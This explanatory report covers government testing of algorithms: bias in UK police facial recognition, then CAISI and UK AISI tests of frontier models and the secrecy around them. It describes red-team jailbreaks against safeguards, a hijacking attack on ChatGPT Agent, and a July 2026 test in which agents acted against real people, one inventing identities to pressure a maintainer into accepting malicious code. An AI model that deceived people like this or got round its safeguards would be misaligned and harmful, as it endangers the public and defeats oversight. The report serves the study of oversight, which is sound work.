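Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates forces, raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change within about a month.

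The forces may have had a point, since some of the lost matches would have been correct, and a high threshold probably removes more correct matches when photographs are blurred than it did in NPL's test. But the fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how many good leads police lost, because it includes both correct and incorrect matches. Police inspectors later found that many forces didn't keep enough information to judge how well their searches worked, so those forces would have struggled to find out.

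The public did not learn of this for more than a year. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* says that ministers first heard of the bias in October 2024 and that NPL delivered its final report in April 2025. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had heard of the bias only the week before. ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police. NPL tested the algorithm competently and reported its findings, but the Home Office, as its customer, decided when to publish them.

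The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) was much vaguer than NPL's tables. It said that "in a limited set of circumstances" the algorithm was more likely to wrongly include people from some groups in its results, and that it found the right person in over 99% of searches at the setting police used. In NPL's table, the rate exceeds 99% only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups become large. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold police used.

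Police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. NPL had tested the algorithm, which can run at settings with no significant difference between groups. That fits NIST's 2019 finding about Idemia, though NPL's test photographs are not enough to determine how the algorithm will perform on CCTV. In December 2025, the Home Office planned to start operational testing early in 2026. By November 2026, it expected police to be able to use the algorithm in 2027, and Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, complained that police were still using the old one.

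The police were also using an old version of the software, 5.5, when Cognitec was already selling 5.9. Cognitec told Biometric Update that its updates had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). ID Tech Wire had listed Cognitec among the top performers in NIST's 2024 results, but a developer's progress in those rankings doesn't help people if the police don't install its updates.

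In November 2026, the UK government announced a new law and an independent watchdog with the power to pause deployments. Police will have to show evidence from independent tests that their technology isn't biased by age, gender or race, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. This would give test results legal weight that they have lacked. But the Cognitec algorithm had no false positives for any group at a threshold of 0.90 and large differences between groups at 0.80, so a force could meet the requirement with results from 0.90 and then operate at 0.80, unless the rules require police to use the threshold at which the software passed.

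### Wrongful arrests

High test scores haven't prevented police from stopping the wrong people. Big Brother Watch cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours. Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, is suing the Metropolitan Police after its live cameras misidentified him. By his account, officers detained him for 30 minutes.

Nobody knows how common such cases are, partly because records are poor. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. A year later, the police inspectorate said that it couldn't establish whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Forces must audit 1% of their searches, but figures in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* suggest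 that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had done so.

The inspectors also found human errors that testing an algorithm can't reveal. About a third of officers didn't know or weren't sure that a face match doesn't count as evidence of identity, and some investigators acted on a match without checking it. A more accurate algorithm will give these officers fewer wrong matches, but it might also make them less likely to check.

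### The effect on public trust

No survey seems to have measured whether NIST's or NPL's results changed people's trust in face recognition. When the ICO asked people what matters most in regulating police use of the technology, 53% named accuracy, 35% proper training for officers and 33% safeguards against bias (*Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use*, 2026). Government tests measure accuracy and bias, so people might well care about the results if they heard of them.

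The Home Office published research on public attitudes in December 2025, but APCC (2025), the association of elected police commissioners, noted that it came out alongside NPL's findings. The people surveyed therefore can't have been reacting to those findings. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, a November 2026 press release from the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, said that the public generally supports searches of this kind. That might mean people knew about the bias and accepted it, or had never heard of it. A survey could distinguish between the two by asking people what they knew about the tests before asking whether they trusted the police to use the technology.

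## Government tests of frontier models before and after release

Unlike a face recognition algorithm, which does one job, a frontier model can do thousands, and its developer has usually trained it to refuse the dangerous ones. Testers need the developer's help to find out what such a model could do for a criminal, and governments get that help through voluntary agreements.

### The agreements

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced that the institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies. By the end of that year, the American and British institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1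 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, and UK AISI had published accounts of both tests.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, Axios reported, CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect directives from the commerce secretary and President Trump's AI Action Plan. All five major American developers now take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

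*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports, citing NIST, that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. That count includes tests of both unreleased and released models, and it doesn't show how thorough the tests were. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings and bring in specialists from other agencies. That should help with subjects like weapons, where much of the expertise is secret, but outsiders can't check classified results.

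CAISI's independence from politicians looks weak. Congress hasn't given it a permanent legal basis, and the White House can change its leadership at will. In the spring of 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job as its director after four days. Tom's Hardware cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. A tester's ties to a company it tests are a reasonable concern, although Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. But a director who can be removed that quickly will find it hard to publish something the White House dislikes.

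### How a test runs

Developers protect a model mainly by training it to refuse dangerous requests and by adding separate filters that scan users' messages and the model's replies. Edwards reports that developers often give CAISI versions of their models with these safeguards reduced or removed.

Without access to a version of the model with its safeguards off, a tester might learn only that the model refused to help with an attack. The model could still be very good at attacks, and anyone who later got past the safeguards could use that ability. Testers therefore measure what the model can do without safeguards, and separately test how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

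In one test of safeguards, CAISI gave models 30 clearly malicious requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a way of wording or disguising a request that gets it past a model's safeguards. Testers work hard to find a universal jailbreak because it works on many different requests.

Developers have given government testers access that ordinary users do not have. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving testers versions of its models ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on a less protected version and then refine it. Anthropic also shared design documents, a record of known weaknesses and the live scores that its filters gave each message. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes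 similar access for UK AISI, including prototypes of unreleased safeguards and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts.

Criminals lack the advantages that government testers have, so some of the flaws these testers find would be very hard for anyone else to discover. I don't think this counts against the tests, because an attacker may have months to look for flaws, while a government team often has weeks.

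The time allowed for testing varies widely. UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. Anthropic had daily contact with the testers at critical stages. Both companies concluded that ongoing testing finds more than a single test before launch. Computing budgets also affect results. UK AISI has found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them run for longer, so a test that is rushed or short on computing power can make a model look less capable than it is.

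Testers report what they find to the developer, who decides what to fix. The public may learn the results from the tester, from the developer or not at all. UK AISI regularly publishes findings on named models, while CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026.

### Flaws that developers fixed

The clearest case is CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its staff found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computers the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on other websites. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the full attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the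 flaws within one business day.

This is good evidence that a government team can find flaws a leading developer has missed. It also supports testing after release, since CAISI found them in a product people were already using.

UK AISI's work on biological safeguards produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded by changing the product, changing how it enforced its rules, or retraining its filters. According to OpenAI, the institute believed the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

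Anthropic reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak that hid harmful exchanges from the company's filters. It says it then redesigned the safeguard to deal with the whole class of attack instead of blocking only that example. The testers also found other weaknesses, both before and after Anthropic released the models.

Nearly all of these details come from the two companies, which published their accounts on the same day and chose which flaws to describe. NIST confirmed that the companies had made concrete security improvements because of CAISI's work, but referred readers to the companies' posts for details. Neither company mentions a flaw that it decided not to fix.

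UK AISI's measurements also suggest that safeguards have improved. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the time government testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried. Developers were also working on safeguards for their own reasons, so the increase doesn't show how much the government's testing contributed.

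### The Zero Energy test

UK AISI's December 2026 report on two OpenAI models is a good example of an informative publication. The institute had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. Models had to gain control of the most protected part of the network, where the fictional company kept its research. Unlike in earlier simulations, the designers hadn't planted a route for an attacker to find. The models received the goal but no hints.

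The table compares the results with those the AI Security Institute published earlier in 2026 for two easier simulations.

| Simulated network | Model | Runs in which the model succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
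| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (strongly defended) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy separated the two Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol as sharply as a test can. Twelve runs also support a fairly strong conclusion, because a model that succeeded less than 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

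GPT-6.2 Astra was faster and cheaper than GPT-6 Astra, though their success rates don't show a clear difference. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

The jump from no successes to all successes probably exaggerates how much the models improved. A long attack can fail at a single difficult step, so a moderate improvement that gets a model past that step can turn constant failure into constant success. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found a more gradual change across many tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of Irregular's easy challenges, compared with 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 17%. Neither model solved any in the top category. Both the private and government testers found a large improvement.

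UK AISI was open about what the test left out. The network had automatic defences but no security staff, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most companies rely on.

The most serious limitation was a setup error that let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute's explanation that the models had in effect started from "a position of assumed compromise". The results are therefore evidence of what the models can do once inside a network, not of whether they can get in. The comparison between models is probably still sound, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage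 and failed anyway. The institute plans to fix the error and test both starting positions.

### What the result meant for OpenAI's risk rating

Under OpenAI's own rules for rating the dangers of its models, a model can reach the top cybersecurity rating, "Critical", by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Zero Energy closely resembles that definition. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute judged the models' behaviour to support OpenAI's Critical rating for both.

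People usually worry that a company will understate the risks of its own product, but it might also overstate them, because having built something alarmingly powerful attracts publicity. Sceptics therefore had some reason to doubt the company's rating until a tester with nothing to sell reached a similar view. That result only partly supports the rating, because a simulation without defenders is easier to attack than many real targets.

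The publication also prompted Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped with the design, to tell organisations to disconnect systems that don't need internet access and to fix weaknesses within hours, not days. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the NCSC also warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but noted that the simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones. The NCSC admitted that none of its advice was new, and it is unknown whether organisations will follow it.

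Customers could buy GPT-6.2 Astra for two weeks before the findings came out, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI replied that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stronger safeguards. This is a fair point about the immediate danger, but the report doesn't measure how well those safeguards work.

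### Trends across models

Comparing models over time can show how quickly the risks are changing, which a report on one model can't. The AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 systems. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. On software tasks that take a person an hour, models succeeded more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. The length of some cybersecurity tasks that models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

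These figures are useful because one tester produced them for models from many developers, whereas each company's announcement covers the tests it prefers. They also went out of date quickly. By May 2026, the institute had found that the doubling was getting faster and that recent models were ahead of the trend. It kept raising its forecasts during the year, but they were still too low. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy. Because the institute publishes its forecasts, outsiders can judge it as well as the models, and can see that it has tended to underestimate progress.

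### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

CAISI's best-known public reports cover models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so CAISI didn't need an agreement with the company to test them.

In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model did better on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

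CAISI's neutrality is open to question because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business, and because the president's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The choice of questions can also favour one side. CAISI counted how often models repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, but NIST's announcement mentions no similar count for misleading American ones.

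The methods and results of CAISI's later work are the best reply. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it chose its benchmarks in advance, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly. Some of the results, shown here as the percentage of tasks solved, favoured DeepSeek over Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

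| Benchmark | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics competition (OTIS-AIME) | 92% | 97% |
| Scientific reasoning (FrontierScience) | 72% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 79% | 74% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, not public) | 60% | 44% |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 46% | 32% (estimated from a subset) |

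To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing that gives each model an ability score θ and each task a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is

P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converted the ability scores to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. By this formula, DeepSeek V4 would have about an even chance of solving a task that Opus 4.6 would solve three times in four. The table shows that DeepSeek V4 was ahead in mathematics and well behind in hacking, differences that a single score does not show. Its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets, and CAISI weighted all five equally.

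CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek may have reported the benchmarks that suited it, like the salesman in Milgrom's model. CAISI fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them after seeing the results, but it could still have chosen ones on which American models were already known to do well.

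CAISI also published findings that were awkward for the United States. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was fairly favourable to another Chinese model. None of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, and it refused most plainly malicious hacking requests, although it never refused to help develop attacks when the request was not framed as openly malicious.

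The safeguard comparisons are still unfair in one way, because CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested the American ones with the filters that their developers provide to the public. The tests therefore excluded any filters that Z.ai adds to its online service. CAISI disclosed this and warned that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. Its approach is better suited to estimating what someone could do with a downloaded model than to comparing the services that ordinary customers use.

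UK AISI's tests, the nearest thing to an outside check, support CAISI's general conclusion. The institute found that on cybersecurity, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap lies between DeepSeek's figure of two months and CAISI's of eight, though CAISI's also covers four other subjects. The two institutes agree closely on GLM-5.2's cybersecurity skills, since CAISI matched it with a model released four months earlier. But UK AISI is a close partner of CAISI, and the two have jointly tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, so confirmation from a country outside the alliance would be more convincing. UK AISI's comparison also doesn't settle the dispute about security, because it measured hacking ability and not resistance to jailbreaks or hijacking.

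### A test that reached real people

Testing dangerous abilities can itself be dangerous. In July 2026, UK AISI gave AI agents a hacking challenge with their filters off and internet access, and some of them took action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the volunteer maintainer, who refused the code.

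The institute found no evidence of harm, but it admitted that several cases had come close to causing it. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and hadn't reconsidered that decision as models became more capable. Some agents also had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible within its limits. General security monitoring detected the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The institute then tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring, and ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

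The test exposed the public to a risk that wouldn't otherwise have existed, at least not then. But it also revealed persistent deception of a kind the institute hadn't seen before in the real world, and the institute published its own mistakes, which other testers can now avoid.

### Whether the tests make AI safer

The fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic are improvements, but it is hard to tell how much safer they made anyone. As with face recognition, there is no similar group of untested developers for comparison, and Chinese developers differ in too many other ways to serve as one. Still, CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to attack than earlier Chinese models, which suggests that safeguards can improve without a government team helping the developer before release.

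The developers might also have found the same flaws themselves. OpenAI's safeguards had more than 5,000 hours of other testing, and UK AISI still produced over a dozen reports, which is some evidence that the institute's testing added something. Comparing the flaws that the company and the government found separately would give better evidence.

Suppose a company finds 40 flaws and a government team finds 15, with five on both lists. The company found a third of the government team's flaws, so it has probably found about a third of all flaws, which puts the total at around 40 × 15 / 5 = 120. The two teams have found 50 between them, so about 70 would remain undiscovered. If 12 of the 15 were on both lists, the estimated total would be only 50, and the government would have added just three. The method assumes that the two teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find.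 Anthropic gave testers its list of known weaknesses, which makes them more efficient but makes this estimate unreliable. A developer could withhold the list for the first week of a test and publish the overlap afterwards.

There is even less evidence that a government test has delayed a release. Mathrubhumi reports that OpenAI delayed public access to GPT-6 Astra after the model reached OpenAI's Critical threshold, but OpenAI had based its early warning on its own preliminary tests. No public account appears to show CAISI or UK AISI stopping or postponing the release of a model that its developer wanted to release. Neither can forbid a release, so a developer that disagreed with their findings could release the model anyway.

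Government tests have had more effect on how models are safeguarded at release. OpenAI strengthened the biological safeguards in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 while UK AISI was attacking them, and Anthropic strengthened early versions of its filters in the same way before releasing Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both developers had invited the testers early enough to change the product and had engineers ready to act on the findings.

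## Test results that governments withhold

The public knows about the fixes at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly because the two companies chose to describe them. Government testers can also withhold their findings, and in 2026 the US government increasingly did. Official documents establish part of what happened, but some important details come from reporters' anonymous sources.

### An unpublished report from 2024

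An earlier case had no obvious link to national security. In October 2024, a few dozen researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Virginia, in an exercise NIST helped to organise. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data, and exposed gaps in NIST's guidance on AI risks. NIST never published the report on the exercise. WIRED revealed this in August 2025, citing unnamed sources who said that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. Their account suggests that NIST withheld the documents without being ordered to.

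### How CAISI's public role shrank

Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026 before Chris Fall took over. On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The announcement had disappeared from the department's website by 11 May, as Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Neither the department nor the White House immediately explained why.

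President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified process that measures their hacking skills. Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. "Trusted partners", which the government helps to choose, get access next. The order doesn't mention CAISI, and it gives the Commerce Department, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role.

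A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The Hindustan Times also ran the article, under the title *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Its unnamed sources also said that the White House had ordered the deletion in May. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying either claim.

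Senator Ted Budd responded to the report in a letter to Cairncross on 26 June (U.S. Senate, 2026). He asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing its research where possible, because open findings help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

Fall resigned in August after about three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but an official said the appointment had always been temporary, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but hadn't named one by early November.

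### What CAISI has published since June

CAISI still published some results. It finished its report on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and on 23 July it published a joint assessment with UK AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. In that assessment, CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting it.

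By 5 December, NIST had also announced new guidance from the unit. One document covers how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI. Another is a draft on measuring how much AI improves what people can do, open for comment until February 2027. The unit still publishes methods and has published tests of Chinese models, so the widely repeated claim that it has stopped publishing is too broad. However, its news lists include no report since June on a named American model.

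They don't show one for 2025 or early 2026 either. As of June, the model reports from that period on NIST's list are about DeepSeek, and the last on American models are the joint reports with the British institute from late 2024. The instruction to stop publishing may have changed less than it appears, because CAISI was hardly publishing anything on American models by then.

CAISI may publish more about the flaws of Chinese models because anyone can download them, so it can test them without promising the developers confidentiality. But the 2024 reports show that American developers will sometimes agree to publication. A less innocent explanation is that the Commerce Department promotes American business and has little interest in publicising the flaws of American products. Whatever the reason, someone who reads only CAISI's recent reports will learn much more about the flaws of Chinese models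 than about those of American ones.

The Kimi K3 assessment also weakens the argument that results like these are too dangerous to publish. An attacker could learn from it that a model due for free download would attempt a cyberattack when asked, and roughly how far it would get. CAISI evidently thought the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk.

### The unpublished framework

The executive order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for how developers give the government access to their models. On 3 August, a White House official said the framework was complete but wouldn't describe it. The order doesn't make the framework classified, but the official said the government wouldn't "broadcast" things merely because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

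Outsiders know the framework's contents only through anonymous sources. They told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. Another Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that companies at an August White House meeting about the framework couldn't scan or photograph the document and were mostly relying on memory. Companies will probably struggle to follow the rules consistently if they aren't allowed to keep a copy.

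CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. The public learned from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had submitted its Astra model for review.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September. In its *Complaint* (2026), the group said it wanted the framework's text, the names of the participants, the legal basis, and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but not the classified benchmarks. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but at the end of October the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI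 Testing Framework*.

*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's list of 30 records about its AI framework, totalling 60 pages, all of which it withheld. The framework and a draft executive order are seven pages each, and the other 46 pages are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and reveal companies' confidential customer lists.

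The customer lists are a plausible reason to withhold the messages, but they don't explain withholding the framework. The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The government may have classified the document since then, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

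### Political control

In November, the Associated Press reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer specific questions about it. According to the version on ABC News, critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the unit more attention and money. The story gives no example of an altered finding.

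Political control is much more worrying when findings are secret, because an official who changes a secret report is much less likely to be caught. If CAISI published its results, the developer, CAISI's own staff, or another laboratory that repeated the test could expose an official who changed a number. The British Home Office didn't alter the National Physical Laboratory's findings on biased police software, but because it controlled publication, the public waited about eight months for the final report. Criminals could have made little use of those findings, so the delay is hard to defend on security grounds.

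Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of a bill called the FRONTIER Act, argues that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). CAISI is already a civilian agency, so moving oversight there wouldn't be enough unless the law also protected its director and its right to publish.

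OpenAI has also lobbied for a stronger CAISI. This could mean that the unit's testers are good, since a company gains little from having incompetent people examine its models. It could also mean that OpenAI would rather deal with a small, friendly unit than with the NSA.

### The case for secrecy

Some test results would directly help criminals. If CAISI had published the flaws it found in ChatGPT Agent before OpenAI fixed them, attackers could have used them to take over users' sessions. Even a list of what a test covers shows attackers what it might have missed. A developer that has seen the test questions can also train its model to answer them.

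Secrecy also helps testers get access. Developers have shared unprotected models and internal records that they wouldn't want a competitor to see. Sharing is voluntary, so a developer that saw its secrets in a government report could refuse next time. The executive order therefore provides for confidentiality and the protection of intellectual property.

Intelligence agencies have a further reason for secrecy. If the NSA tested whether a model could rediscover a hacking technique that the agency uses, publishing the test would reveal the technique. Leaving the technique out of the test would make the assessment less realistic. Budd, who wants CAISI to publish more, also says the NSA's expertise is needed.

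These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but not everything. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy gave the models' success rates and the test's limitations without publishing instructions for an attack. An attacker would also rarely benefit from knowing which models a government has tested, which types of risk it looked for and when it ran each test.

### Ways to publish part of the work

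Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that CAISI should run public tests alongside the classified ones. Jake Taylor helped set up the unit at NIST in 2023 and now runs an AI company. The public tests would start with biological defence, child safety and ways to trace AI-generated material. Federal agencies could then require evidence from these tests before buying an AI system, which would give developers a commercial reason to take part.

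Taylor's model is NIST's validation of cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data. Since 1995, laboratories have tested these modules against a public standard, FIPS 140, and NIST has listed the ones that pass. The encryption algorithms that protect federal systems are public too. NIST chose the newest algorithms, which are designed to withstand quantum computers, in an open process where outside experts could try to break each candidate. Taylor says this openness is why people trust the standards.

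The comparison with encryption supports publishing standards and methods, but not unfixed flaws. Engineers design encryption to stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the secret key. Nobody has built a frontier model that is secure in this sense, and UK AISI's testers have bypassed the safeguards of every system they have tried. Publishing an encryption algorithm is therefore much safer than publishing a working jailbreak.

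Taylor's proposal would also have to stop developers from training on the tests. NIST already does this in its face recognition programme by keeping the test photographs secret, while publishing its methods and each developer's results. CAISI has the beginnings of a public method in its draft guidance for testing language models, on which it invites comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

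In another U.S. Senate letter (2026), senators asked the administration for an unclassified explanation of its policy on access to models, with a classified annex if necessary. CAISI could likewise publish a summary of its test results and put the technical details in a classified annex.

Testers can delay publishing details of flaws that a developer can fix. Security researchers often give a company a fixed period, commonly 90 days, before they describe a flaw in public. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry and prevents officials from postponing an embarrassing report indefinitely. Some dangers, such as a model's general knowledge of biology, have no quick fix, so the details might have to stay secret for much longer.

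When results can't be published, a second group of experts could check the classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the NSA both sets the threshold for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that the checking be done by research centres the government already funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and suitable staff and don't depend on money from AI developers.

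This would probably catch some technical errors, but the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, so they are more independent of developers than of the government. The public would also have to rely on the centres' assurance that the work was sound. Liu's other proposal, that NIST should publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, would make the process more transparent at little risk to security. A hospital or a small software company could then find out why it didn't qualify for early access.

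### What a secret test can achieve

A test can make people safer even if its results are secret. Suppose again that 70% of models are good, and that a strict test passes 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Developers agree to hold back half of the models that fail. Out of 1,000 models, this keeps 120 of the 300 bad ones off the market, along with about 18 good ones.

The public sees only which models are released. The table shows how confident a well-informed person should be that a newly released model is good.

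| What the public knows about the model | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|
| It passed the test | 92% |
| It took the test, but the result is secret | 79% |
| It may have taken the test, as half of all models do | 74% |
| No test took place | 70% |

The American framework is closest to the third row, because companies don't have to say whether they took part. The actual situation is worse than that row, because the public also doesn't know how strict the tests are or how often developers hold back a model that fails. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the right answer is 74% or 70%.

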